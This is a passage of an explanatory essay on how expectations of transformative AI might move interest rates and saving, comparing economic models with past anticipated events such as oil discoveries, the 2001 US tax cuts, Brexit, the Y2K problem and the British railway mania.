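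The main results of Chow and colleagues exclude cases in which the growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, while transformative AI as they define it would raise growth by almost 30 points. Applying their average estimate to growth of 30% would give a real interest rate of about 17%, roughly half of what log utility implies, but nobody knows whether the relationship holds at such high growth. In their data, changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

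A correlation between growth forecasts and interest rates does not show that the forecasts affect the rates. When a country recovers from a crisis, for example, both may rise together. Chow and colleagues planned to test for causation using announcements of new patents, which should change expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but they had not finished the test in the 2023 draft. By December 2024 they had retitled the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* and stated in its abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher rates. The June 2026 version keeps the main argument. Andrews and Farboodi describe the paper's evidence as a correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. They also found that American bond yields fell around the release of major AI models, which fits poorly with the simplest version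 of the theory.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In the interest-rate formula, faster expected growth and a higher risk of extinction both raise the rate, although they have opposite effects on human welfare. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society decides how many years to use it.

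Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and a 1% risk of extinction, which is an expected loss of 6%, so using AI is worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to additional consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss. With log utility, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and society has accepted about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

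If the value of additional consumption falls faster, with σ at 0.5 instead of 1, society stops after four or five years, having run a risk of about 4%. This modest change in an assumption is enough to make a reckless society cautious, and it also makes interest rates respond more strongly to expected growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that models which count only consumption, utility or survival leave out much of what would make life after AGI good.

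### Maresca's race for wealth

A single household can choose how much to save and what to own, but not how much AI risk society runs. In the basic formula, expecting growth makes a household save less. But people may also save more in order to own a larger share of the AI that replaces them, as *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes.

In Maresca's model, everyone works for a wage until transformative AI arrives. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labor stays the same, but the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its capital on the day AI arrives, compared with the average:

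share of AI labor ∝ (household's capital / average capital)^λ

The parameter λ sets how much a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, as if the government gave each one an AI worker to replace its lost job. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more. The shares never change after AI arrives, so households have to compete for them beforehand, without knowing when it will arrive. Maresca takes their beliefs about the date from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra or from Metaculus.

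Suppose every household owns $100,000 of capital, there is a 5% chance that AI will arrive next year, and an average share of AI labor would then be worth $200,000. With λ at 1, a household that adds $1,000 to its capital gets 1% more AI labor, worth $2,000 if AI arrives and $100 on average. That is an extra return of 10%, on top of an ordinary return of perhaps 3%. Leaving risk aside, the household would borrow at any rate below 13% to buy capital. But nobody would lend below 13%, since a lender could buy capital instead, so the interest rate rises to 13%.

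Maresca's full model gives results of this size:

| Beliefs about when AI arrives | One-year rate, λ = 0 | One-year rate, λ = 1 | Thirty-year rate, λ = 0 | Thirty-year rate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

One-year rates stay near 3% without the race, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. The race raises them to between 10% and 16%, with higher rates under the Metaculus forecast because it puts more probability on the next few years. Making wealth matter even more, by raising λ to 4, has a limited effect and gives one-year rates of 10.87% and 18.51%.

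### How rates and saving can rise together

More saving usually lowers interest rates, because lenders have to compete for borrowers. In Maresca's model, households initially save about 80% of output, yet rates are still high. Without the race, they would consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, running down its capital because they expect to be rich later.

Rates and saving can rise together because households are eager to own capital but reluctant to lend. Only capital counts toward a household's share of AI labor, so a bond has to pay enough extra to make up for the share the lender gives up. The increased saving adds to the stock of machines and buildings, which lowers the ordinary return on them. In the example, if that return drops from 3% to 2%, the interest rate is still 12%.

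If every household adds $1,000 to its capital, each has the same share of AI labor as before. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because all households would be better off if they agreed to save less, but any household that saved less on its own would fall behind.

The high rates depend heavily on the assumption that bonds don't count as wealth when AI labor is allocated. It is hard to see why a household with $100,000 in one-year bonds should get less AI labor than one with $100,000 in machines. If bonds counted too, borrowing to buy capital would no longer get a household more AI labor, because the debt would cancel out the purchase. Bonds and capital would then have to pay about the same return. Households would still have an incentive to save, but heavy saving would lower the return on capital and so tend to reduce interest rates. The model therefore gives more reason to think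 that expected AI could set off a race to save than that the race would push one-year rates to 16%.

### Whether ownership would follow wealth

Maresca assumes the link between wealth and AI labor rather than deriving it from how markets or politics work. The paper suggests that λ may well be above 1, since the richest may have the most power to secure AI systems. But there is no estimate of λ from data, and it could be lower for several reasons.

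Money can't always buy the relevant assets. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models an economy in which investors cannot trade privately held AI capital. They buy shares in public AI companies as the next best protection, and those shares become expensive. A household in that position could save for years and still own little of the AI that replaces its labor. Chow and colleagues note that a state could also nationalize a company that developed transformative AI, and that some AI companies might promise to give away profits above a certain level. If the state then shared the income equally, λ would be 0 and households would have no reason to compete for it by saving more. A credible promise to share the income could reduce that competition before transformative AI existed.

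The model also fixes the amount of AI labor, so one household can gain only if another loses. In reality, savings can pay for more chips and data centers, and so for more AI labor. They may also bring transformative AI forward, in which case saving would help everyone by delivering the benefits sooner. Maresca acknowledges that the arrival date probably depends on investment, and has replied to this objection that both effects are probably at work, but that the model was meant to isolate the competition between households.

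The reply is reasonable for a model of interest rates, but it weakens the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. How much it does so depends on where the savings go, because money that bids up the price of existing houses or shares doesn't fund AI development. An earlier arrival is also a benefit only if the AI is safe. If it isn't, the race leaves people with less consumption now and less time to prepare.

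### Why the same expectation could lower rates

*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) reaches the opposite result. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

The models differ in who can buy which assets. In the later one, some households live on wages and have no access to risky investments. They expect AI to take their income, so they save as much as they can, according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. They have to put those savings in safe assets such as bonds, whereas people in the earlier model sell bonds to buy capital. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities."

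The later model seems closer to the position of a worker with a savings account and no shares. Ricardo Caballero (2026), as summarized by Andrews and Farboodi, describes another way that AI could lower interest rates. If the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households, who save a larger share of what they receive, the supply of savings grows and rates fall. In both cases, we can infer little about interest rates from average growth unless we also know who receives the growth and who buys the bonds.

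### Whether ordinary households plan this way

All these models assume that people look decades ahead and adjust their saving. There is some evidence that they do when the news concerns their own lives. Chow and colleagues review studies of how life expectancy affects saving. In Malawi, Baranov and Kohler found that people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment gave them longer to live. In an experiment there, Ciancio and colleagues corrected people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock. Among Americans with the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that those who learned of it early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

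These people had learned something definite about themselves, usually from a clinic or a researcher. A forecast that AI may transform the economy by 2040 is vaguer, and experts disagree about it. The nearest parallel is the fear of nuclear war, a danger that people shared and could do little about. Slemrod compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that national saving tended to be lower where more people thought war likely, though evidence from so few countries is only suggestive.

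Interest rates could still respond if most households ignored AI. Chow and colleagues cite a model where long-term rates reflect the future because financial markets look ahead, even though consumers are shortsighted. Maresca's race to save requires many more households to take part. Its forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, and Maresca accepts that most households probably don't share them. Maresca also accepts that a saving rate of 80% is extreme; a family with an income of $50,000 would have to live on $10,000.

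A real race to save would therefore involve mainly people who already have money to spare. In the model, everyone saves equally and so keeps the same share, but if only the wealthy can save more, and ownership of AI does follow wealth, families who spend their whole income on rent and food will fall further behind. Saving a little more is a sound precaution for households that can afford it, since the savings are useful even if transformative AI never comes. Surveys of people's saving plans are a more direct test of how many would do so.

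## Past events that were known in advance

Models of saving predict how people would prepare for a distant change, but nobody can test them on transformative AI until it arrives or fails to. Some past events offer a partial test, because people learned of them years ahead. If a country discovers oil in 2000 and pumps none before 2005, any effect of the discovery in between comes from what people expect. The same is true of a tax cut that has become law but hasn't taken effect, and of a vote to leave a trading bloc, before the country has left.

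### The years before the oil flows

*News Shocks in Open Economies* (Arezki, Ramey and Sheng, 2016) studies discoveries of at least 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas. Production starts four to six years after a discovery on average. The data cover up to 180 countries between 1970 and 2012, with 371 cases of a country making such a discovery in a given year. The paper compares each country with itself at other times and removes changes that affected all countries at once, such as a jump in the world oil price.

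The comparison works only if the timing of a discovery is close to random, and it seems to be. Earlier investment and foreign borrowing did not help predict discoveries. The main results also held when the economists excluded discoveries that people might have expected because another had come a year earlier.

To measure the size of the news, they estimated the revenue each field would bring and discounted it for the wait and for political risk. The median discovery was worth 9% of a year's output. A discovery of that size had these effects:

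| Measure | Before production | After production starts |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Rises from the first year | Peaks in the sixth year, 0.15% of GDP above normal, then returns to normal |
| Saving | Below normal for about five years | Above normal |
| Current account (lending to the rest of the world minus borrowing from it) | Falls by 0.21% of GDP | Rises to a peak of 0.4% of GDP |
| Output | No clear change | Peaks in the eighth year, 0.28% above normal |
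| Employment rate | Starts to fall at once | Stays below normal for several more years |

A country with oil can borrow abroad, unlike the closed economy in the simplest model of news, so it can save less and invest more at the same time. In the 1970s, Norway borrowed to build its North Sea oil industry while its saving declined, and by 1977 its current account deficit was close to 15% of GDP.

The fall in employment fits the simplest model, in which people who feel richer work less. It may also reflect a shift of activity toward the oil industry, which needs a lot of equipment and few workers. The investment boom did not raise employment, and for five years it did not raise total output either.

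These estimates are averages. Those for consumption are imprecise, and the rise in output is no longer statistically significant when the economists record only whether a country found oil, not how much. The study covers only one kind of news, about a resource whose quantity engineers can estimate and whose price anyone can look up. We cannot infer from it how much of the ordinary business cycle comes from news.

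The response also depends on how far away the event is. *Short-Run and Long-Run News* (L'Huillier, Simon and Shakhnov, 2025) compares oil discoveries with giant discoveries of copper, gold and other minerals. A mine typically takes about 11 years to start producing, roughly twice as long as an oil field. Investment and foreign borrowing changed within the first few years after an oil discovery, but changed little for four years after a mineral discovery.

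L'Huillier and colleagues attribute the delay to limits on borrowing. Lenders want collateral, and a mine ten years from opening offers little until it is partly built. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found the delay only in countries that were relatively closed to foreign finance. Households that expect to gain from AI in the 2030s are in a similar position to those countries, since no bank will accept the expected gains as collateral. A large AI company can raise money on its prospects much more easily, so it may respond years before households do.

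### Borrowing against income that has not arrived

When Ghana found oil in 2007, its president, John Kufuor, predicted that the country was "going to fly". Between 2014 and 2016 economic growth dropped below 4%, although the International Monetary Fund had forecast more than 7%. Cust and Mihalyi (2017), in *The Presource Curse*, note that Ghana followed its own rule and saved $484 million of oil revenue, but also borrowed $4.5 billion on international markets. They call cases like this, where the promise of oil or gas harms an economy before production begins, a "presource curse".

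Ghana is an imperfect example because its oil began to flow around 2011, before growth slumped, and the price of oil crashed in 2014. Still, the country did much of its borrowing in anticipation of oil revenue. Mozambique fits the definition better. After it found large gas fields in 2009 and 2010, the IMF forecast average growth of 7.8% for 2012 to 2016. By the end of that period, growth had fallen to 3.3%, the government's enormous off-budget borrowing had come to light, and no gas had been sold from the new fields.

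To see whether these countries were typical, *Evidence for a Presource Curse?* (Cust and Mihalyi, 2017) compared countries' growth following giant discoveries made after 1988 with the IMF's five-year forecasts. On average, growth fell short of the forecasts by 0.83 percentage points a year more after a discovery than at other times. The difference was 1.35 points in countries where few institutions could restrain the government, and was not statistically clear in countries with stronger institutions.

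A shortfall can also mean that the forecast was too high. Across all countries, discoveries had no clear effect on actual growth. Cust and Mihalyi reply that overoptimistic forecasters would have been wrong about well-governed countries too. This is reasonable, but forecasters who assume that every project will run on schedule would be most wrong about countries with the weakest governments. Delays are common everywhere. The consulting firm Ernst & Young found 73% of oil and gas projects behind schedule, and Kazakhstan's Kashagan field took 13 years to start producing.

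The evidence on institutions is also weaker than the 1.35-point figure suggests. Cust and Mihalyi rated countries by the limits on their rulers' power in 1980 and drew the line between weak and strong where the measured effect was largest, which tends to exaggerate that effect. With the strictest cutoff, which leaves only a small group of countries, growth after discoveries beat the forecasts. In the group they classed as weakly governed, actual growth fell by about 0.8 points a year, though the estimate is only marginally significant. They found no effect on growth over 15 years or more.

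They did not test why growth disappointed. *The ‘Fiscal Presource Curse’* (Ruzzante and Sobrinho, 2022) tracks government debt in 171 countries. In the ten years after a giant discovery, debt rose by a total of about 15% of GDP, and by more where institutions were weak. Some of this borrowing may have been sensible, because a country that will be richer has reason to borrow. But the risk of a debt crisis also rose within the first few years, which suggests that governments borrowed more than they safely could. The increase came mainly from oil and gas discoveries, and the estimate for minerals is imprecise.

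The two bodies of evidence do not fully agree. Arezki and colleagues found that private companies did all the additional investing, and that government consumption did not rise until production began. Perhaps a minority of governments spent heavily but too few did so to raise the average, or perhaps much of the debt dates from later in the decade, after production had begun.

Optimistic forecasts can make overborrowing easier. Cust and Mihalyi found that when the IMF raised a country's growth forecast, investors then gave the country a better credit score, even after accounting for its past growth. A better score usually means cheaper loans, so an overly optimistic forecast can help a government take on the debt that later slows its growth.

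Politicians also face voters who have heard about the find. The economist Paul Collier calculated that a discovery of 500 million barrels, spread over Ghana's population and 20 years of production, might yield only $30 in government revenue per person. Research by Frynas, Wood and Hinks, which Cust and Mihalyi cite, found that the hope of oil increased pressure to spend and worsened governance in São Tomé and Príncipe and in Madagascar, although neither country had made a major discovery.

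Tanzania found gas offshore in 2010, a year after its neighbor Mozambique. Tanzania kept its debt low and passed a law limiting its budget, and its economic growth rose from 6% to 7%. Seven years later, the expected investment in gas had still not come. This was a preparatory response, because the government had lost little by being cautious.

### Waiting for a tax cut

People may also respond to good news by waiting. In 2001 the US Congress cut income taxes but phased most of the cuts in over five years. Before the law, American workers kept an average of 63.8 cents of each additional dollar they earned, and from 2006 they would keep 65.6 cents. That gave them a small reason to put off some work.

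House and Shapiro (2006) simulated the effect in *Phased-In Tax Cuts and Economic Activity*. As in the simplest model of news, households consume more and work less as soon as the law passes, because their take-home wage has hardly changed yet. Employment falls by 0.37%, or about 488,000 jobs, and output and investment also fall. In 2003 Congress brought the remaining cuts forward, which removed the reason to wait. House and Shapiro attribute about half of the mid-2003 rebound in output to this change.

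These figures come from a model in which households know the whole tax schedule and adjust to it at once. House and Shapiro also assume that people change their hours quite readily when pay changes, though they acknowledge that much of the research on workers finds a weaker response. Without some supporting data, it is hard to believe that nearly half a million jobs depended on a difference of two cents in the dollar.

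Mertens and Ravn (2012), in *Empirical Evidence on the Aggregate Effects of Anticipated and Unanticipated US Tax Policy Shocks*, separated American tax changes that came as a surprise from those that the government had announced in advance. Output, investment and hours worked fell between the announcement of a tax cut and its start, then rose once it took effect. In their 2010 working paper, they also write that anticipation of tax changes mattered in several American business cycles.

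They found no significant change in consumption before a cut took effect, whereas households in House and Shapiro's model start spending more immediately. Real households may have been unable to borrow against the tax cut, or may not have noticed it until their pay changed. The evidence therefore supports the general pattern better than it supports House and Shapiro's explanation.

The tax cuts were real and not dangerous in themselves. Their schedule caused the lost output, which Congress could have avoided by cutting taxes at once. Expected AI gives some software buyers a similar incentive to wait, but no law can make next year's software available now.

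### British investment between the vote and the exit

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. Betting markets had given this about a 30% chance. The country left in January 2020 but kept the old trading rules until the end of that year, so firms spent four and a half years expecting trade barriers that did not yet exist.

Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, measured Brexit's consequences by comparing the British economy with those of 33 other countries, and British firms that depended heavily on the EU with firms that did not. For the second comparison, they used a survey of about 7,000 firms that asked how much each had exported to the EU, imported from it and relied on its workers before the vote.

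*The Impact of Brexit on UK Firms* (2019), an earlier study by Bloom and several of the same colleagues, estimated that anticipation of Brexit had reduced investment by about 11% in the three years after the vote. The 2025 paper puts the loss by 2025 at 12% to 18%, and a revised version narrows it to between 12% and 13%. The methods differ somewhat, but if the 2019 and revised estimates are about right, most of the damage to investment came before any trade rule changed.

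Output fell behind more slowly. Born and colleagues, whose work the 2025 paper reviews, estimated a loss of 1.7% to 2.5% by 2018. Bloom and colleagues estimated a loss of 4% to 6% in 2021 and 6% to 8% by 2025. The later figures also include the effects of the new barriers, so only the period before 2021 shows the effect of anticipation alone.

Firms held back investment partly because they expected lower sales and partly because they didn't know what the rules would be. The government and the EU struggled to agree on terms, Parliament rejected the first agreement, and the departure date moved. The final trade deal came a week before it took effect. Managers spent time preparing for Brexit that they could have spent running their businesses, and firms cut back on innovation and information technology. In 2025, with the deal in place, investment was still well below its estimated path without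 Brexit, which suggests that firms had not only been waiting for clarity. The new trade barriers may explain the continued shortfall.

The main complication is Covid, which distorts the comparison between countries because it struck in the middle of the process and affected each country differently. The comparison between firms is less vulnerable, because the firms Brexit hit hardest were not the ones the pandemic hit hardest. But it probably understates the damage, since a firm with no European customers can still lose business when its British customers cut back. The country estimates also depend on how the comparison countries are weighted. The five methods gave investment losses between 13% and 26%, with the largest from one that relies heavily on the fast-growing United States.

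The size of the total loss is also disputed. Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025) reports that Britain's official forecaster put the damage to output at 4%, about half of Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Economists surveyed around the time of the vote had also predicted about 4%. Their forecast was close for the first five years but, if Bloom and colleagues are right, too low over a decade, perhaps because they did not expect the process to take so long.

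### The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 problem had a fixed deadline. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so from January 1, 2000 they might treat 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer could then miscalculate interest, or a warehouse could reject new stock as expired. Programmers knew how to find the faulty dates, correct them and test the result, but the work was tedious. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on it.

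Central banks prepared for a different danger, a self-fulfilling run on sound banks by people who feared computer failures. The Federal Reserve ordered an extra $50 billion in banknotes and opened a special lending facility for banks in October 1999. There was no run, and in January people redeposited much of the extra cash they had withdrawn. The notes cost little to print, and people had less reason to withdraw money early because they knew banks had plenty of cash.

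Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about why. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted, and that many organizations could have waited and fixed whatever failed. Critics of the spending point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which had few serious failures despite doing much less repair work. Defenders answer that these countries depended less on old computer systems and could use corrected software that others had paid for. Programmers also found many real faults during testing, and some would have been costly.

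Comparing organizations that made many Year 2000 repairs with those that made few cannot easily show whether the repairs were worthwhile. A large bank with forty-year-old programs faced more risk than a shop with one new computer, so it spent more. If both got through January without trouble, the bank's repairs may have been essential and the shop may have been right to do nothing. Repairs to banking, power and telephone systems were probably worthwhile, and some of the remaining spending probably was not.

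Preparing for the year 2000 problem also led firms to buy equipment earlier. A company due to replace its computers in 2001 might do so in 1999 to avoid repairing the old ones, and then order none in 2001. Its total spending would hardly change, but a manufacturer that mistook the 1999 orders for lasting growth would build too much capacity. Orders for computers and communications equipment did collapse in 2001. But investment in equipment was still growing in the first half of 2000, and by 2001 the internet boom had ended and many young companies had run out of money. The year 2000 problem probably contributed to the slump, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

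### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The fear of nuclear war is the closest of these cases to the fear that AI will cause human extinction, and also the hardest to measure. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Joel Slemrod compared American saving after 1945 with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it judges the world to be closer to catastrophe. Private saving tended to be lower when the clock was closer to midnight. Slemrod's later comparison of rich countries also linked greater fear of nuclear war to lower saving.

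The magazine's staff moved the clock only every few years, and their opinion may not have matched what ordinary families feared. Inflation, taxes and pensions also changed over the same decades, and with so few movements of the clock, it is difficult to rule out their effects.

Russett and Slemrod (1993) avoided part of the problem in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* by using a survey of individuals. They found that Americans whose fear of nuclear war had eased tended to save more. But as the Cold War ended, people may have become more optimistic about both war and their own finances, and their accounts of why they saved may be unreliable. Together, the studies make it plausible that fear of a catastrophe reduces saving, but they do not show by how much.

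Unlike an oil discovery, the feared war never happened. Families that saved less because they feared it reached retirement with less money, and their lower saving did not make war less likely.

### A date, a remedy and institutions that people trust

The cases differ in whether people knew the date, whether they knew something useful to do, and whether they could rely on institutions to act sensibly.

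| Event | Known date | Known remedy | Institutions | Outcome before the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in Tanzania | No | Yes, limit debt | Low debt and a budget law | Growth rose to 7% |
| Gas in Mozambique | No | Yes, limit debt | Borrowing outside the budget | Growth fell to about 3% |
| US tax cuts of 2001 | Yes | Yes, cut taxes at once | Congress acted after two years | Lower output while people waited |
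| Brexit | It moved | Partial, as trade terms were unknown | Long political deadlock | Investment about 11% lower after three years |
| Year 2000 problem | Yes | Yes, repair and test | Central banks prepared openly | No bank run, some wasted spending |
| Nuclear war | No | None for a household | Outside a household's control | Possibly lower saving |

Knowing the date of a change helps only if there is something useful to do before it. It let programmers finish their repairs in time, but it also meant American workers knew how long to wait for lower taxes. Tanzania did well without knowing when its gas would flow, because its limit on debt didn't depend on the date. Even when British firms had a date, they didn't know which rules to prepare for.

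Institutions seem to matter most when an expectation makes borrowing easy. Tanzania and Mozambique are neighbors that found gas within a year of each other, yet Tanzania limited its debt while Mozambique hid part of its own. But two countries can differ in many other ways, and six events are too few to establish which feature matters most. The selection also favors events with a clear announcement, because economists study the events they can measure.

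Transformative AI has no fixed arrival date. Forecasts differ by decades, and it will probably arrive in stages, so people may not agree even afterwards on when it came. Only some of the possible harms have known remedies. Governments know how to pay unemployment benefits, though not how many people will need them, but nobody knows a reliable way to align a superhuman AI system. Institutional experience is also uneven. Central banks have dealt with investment booms and bank runs, but no institution has a comparable record of controlling how fast rival companies and states develop a technology.

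Transformative AI has no known arrival date, which rules out preparations that must be ready on a particular day and can't be kept up for long. But a government that expects AI to raise its tax revenue can still adopt a budget law like Tanzania's and wait for the money before promising to spend it, whether the gains come in 2030 or 2050.

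## Past technologies whose effects were expected early

A company that waits to build a network may lose the best routes and customers to a rival. British railway companies in the 1840s and American telecom companies in the 1990s built networks for traffic they expected. Railways and the internet did transform the economy, but many people who paid for the early networks lost a lot of money.

### British railways in the 1840s

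Investors in British railways had some reason for optimism. A boom in the 1830s had ended in a fall in share prices, but the lines it funded eventually earned more than government bonds (Odlyzko, 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). Traffic was also growing, and railway receipts rose by 42% between 1842 and 1846 (Campbell and Turner, 2015, *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*). By the autumn of 1845, promoters were planning an estimated 1,263 new railways. The promoters needed approval from Parliament, which alone could force landowners to sell.

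Railway share prices began to fall just as the number of plans peaked. An index of established railway companies in Campbell (2010), *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,718 in August 1845, then fell to 727 in 1850. Construction continued long after the crash because shareholders had paid only a deposit and owed the rest in installments as work proceeded. Spending on construction peaked in 1847 at 6.7% of GDP. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of line in addition to the existing 2,000, and the companies had built about half of the approved mileage by the early 1850s.

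The new lines cost more than promised and carried less traffic. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives figures for new lines in general and for the East Anglian Railway, an extreme case:

| | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile, new lines | About £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 |
| Yearly revenue per mile, new lines | £2,000 | Mostly £1,000 to £1,500 |
| Construction cost per mile, East Anglian | £8,786 | £18,342 |
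| Yearly revenue per mile, East Anglian | £1,070 | £687 (in 1855) |

The promised annual revenue was about 10% of the construction cost. The actual revenue was between 2.5% and 5%, and the companies had to pay for coal and staff out of it.

Established companies joined in even though the expansion hurt them as a group. Dividends across the industry fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850. In 1843 the London and South Western had a monopoly on the route from London to Southampton, but by 1850 passengers could make much of the journey on lines built by three rivals. Across the country, the share of stretches between neighboring stations with no alternative route fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850. Campbell and Turner calculated that most established companies would have faced more competition if they had built nothing while others built the new lines. Larger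 companies also earned more on their capital in 1850, although full profit figures exist for only 17 companies. So a manager could sensibly build a line even if it was likely to lose money.

### Fiber-optic networks in the 1990s

American telecom companies made a similar bet on internet traffic. Investment in information technology rose from 3% of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% at its peak, according to Ahamed (2026), a historian of financial crises. The Dallas Fed estimated that companies spent $90 billion on fiber-optic cable between 1997 and 2001 and laid 39 million miles of fiber. NYU Stern gave figures of $30 billion and 90 million miles, so neither set of figures is reliable.

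A popular claim at the time was that internet traffic doubled every three months, which would mean 16-fold growth in a year. An industry observer quoted by the Richmond Fed said it actually doubled about once a year. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber grew about fivefold, and new equipment raised the capacity of each fiber about a hundredfold. Together, these increases made room for about 500 times as much traffic, while demand grew about fourfold.

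Companies had also built the easy part of the network, the cable between cities, but regulation and the owners of local lines kept many of them from improving the connection to homes and offices. Customers who wanted fast internet service often couldn't buy it, so they couldn't use the capacity between cities. The Dallas Fed cites an estimate that traffic filled less than 3% of the long-distance network in April 2001. Laser Focus World reported an estimate of 5% to 15% and explained that the number of unused fibers exaggerates the waste. Fiber is a small part of the cost of a cable, so a company already digging a trench has reason to include spare fibers.

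Shares in communications equipment makers fell by 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, a loss of $793 billion. When InternetNews published *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, the industry owed $650 billion and had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year. In July 2002 the telecom company WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Telecom cuts and a wider fall in business investment contributed to a recession that lasted from March to November 2001. The recession was short and output fell only mildly, but unemployment kept rising until mid-2003.

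### Why existing companies can lose value first

A new technology can also push share prices down long before it comes into wide use. The total value of American listed companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, according to NBER's *Technology and the Stock Market*. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that investors foresaw the computer revolution and expected established companies to lose from it. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) develops the argument.

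Suppose an established company earns $10 a year and investors discount future profits at 5%. If they expect the profits to last forever, the company is worth $200. If they learn that a competitor with computers will put it out of business in ten years, it is worth $77, although this year's profit is unchanged. The competitor may be worth more than the old company ever was, but its shares aren't on the stock market because it is still private or doesn't exist yet. The stock market therefore falls on news that is good for the economy, and recovers when the new companies list their shares.

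The theory works only if old companies are slow to change, since otherwise they would buy computers and keep their profits. Takeovers must also be an imperfect remedy, as Hobijn and Jovanovic explain in their working paper, because otherwise a buyer could acquire a badly run company cheaply and modernize it. The most doubtful assumption is that investors had foreseen the computer revolution by early 1973. They had some evidence, since Intel had already developed its second computer chip. But oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and inflation was high, which could have depressed shares for years even if investors weren't thinking about computers. The later rise of new computer companies fits the theory but does not show that investors expected it in 1973.

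### How rational learning can look like a bubble

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how share prices can rise and then crash without anyone making a mistake. At first, only a few small companies use the new technology, and nobody knows how productive it is. If it fails, their shareholders lose a little and the rest of the economy is unaffected. As good results come in, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt it. A failure would then make nearly everyone poorer at once, so investors demand a higher return for bearing the risk, which lowers share prices.

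Suppose investors expect a share in the new technology to pay $60 in a year, and the risk is small enough that they accept a 5% return. The share costs $57. Good news raises the expected payment to $100 and the price to $95. More good news then raises the expected payment to $110, but it also convinces investors that the whole economy will depend on the technology, so they now demand a 25% return. The price falls to $88, even though the technology's prospects have improved.

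Investors could not have profited by predicting this fall. Most new technologies never spread through the economy, so at the start nobody knew that the risk would grow. We see a rise and fall each time only when we look back at the technologies that did spread. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in the history of American railroads from 1830 to 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005.

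The explanation fits Britain less well. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested it on daily share prices from the 1840s in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* and found little evidence for it. The collapse in dividends is a simpler explanation. Dividends peaked almost two years after share prices, so shareholders seem to have foreseen the competition before it reduced their income.

Researchers also disagree about whether prices were sensible at the peak. Campbell compared established railways with 20 large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks. After he allowed for risk, dividends and later dividend growth, railway shares were never significantly more expensive. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing that there would be too little demand for the new lines. Both could be right, because Campbell's sample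 contains only railways that were already running in 1843, and their shares could have been fairly priced while people invested heavily in hopeless new ones. His method also uses dividend growth that investors in 1845 could only guess at.

### Whether overbuilding helps later users

According to the blog *just a tourist*, the economist Carlota Perez argues that financial bubbles pay for infrastructure that cautious investors would not fund at the necessary speed or scale. Later users then get it cheaply. Suppose a network costs $10 billion to build, its owner goes bankrupt, and a new owner buys it for $2 billion. The new owner can charge low prices and still make a profit, so customers benefit at the expense of the original investors.

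This works only for the parts that people use. If half of the network never carries traffic, the $5 billion of labor and materials spent on it has helped nobody. Without the bubble, someone might also have built a better network a few years later.

British railways fit Perez's argument fairly well, since the lines of the 1840s stayed in use and the network grew to about 20,000 miles by the First World War. But the historian Mark Casson designed an alternative network that would have provided the same service in 1914 with 13,000 miles. It would have saved about a quarter of the construction cost, or roughly 15% of a year's GDP, as Odlyzko (2016) recounts in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*. Casson blames Parliament for abandoning an attempt at national planning in 1845. Planning could have prevented some duplicate routes, but Odlyzko replies that planners would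 probably have done worse, because they shared the belief of nearly everyone at the time that railways would earn their money from direct lines between big cities. Much of the demand turned out to be for short local trips.

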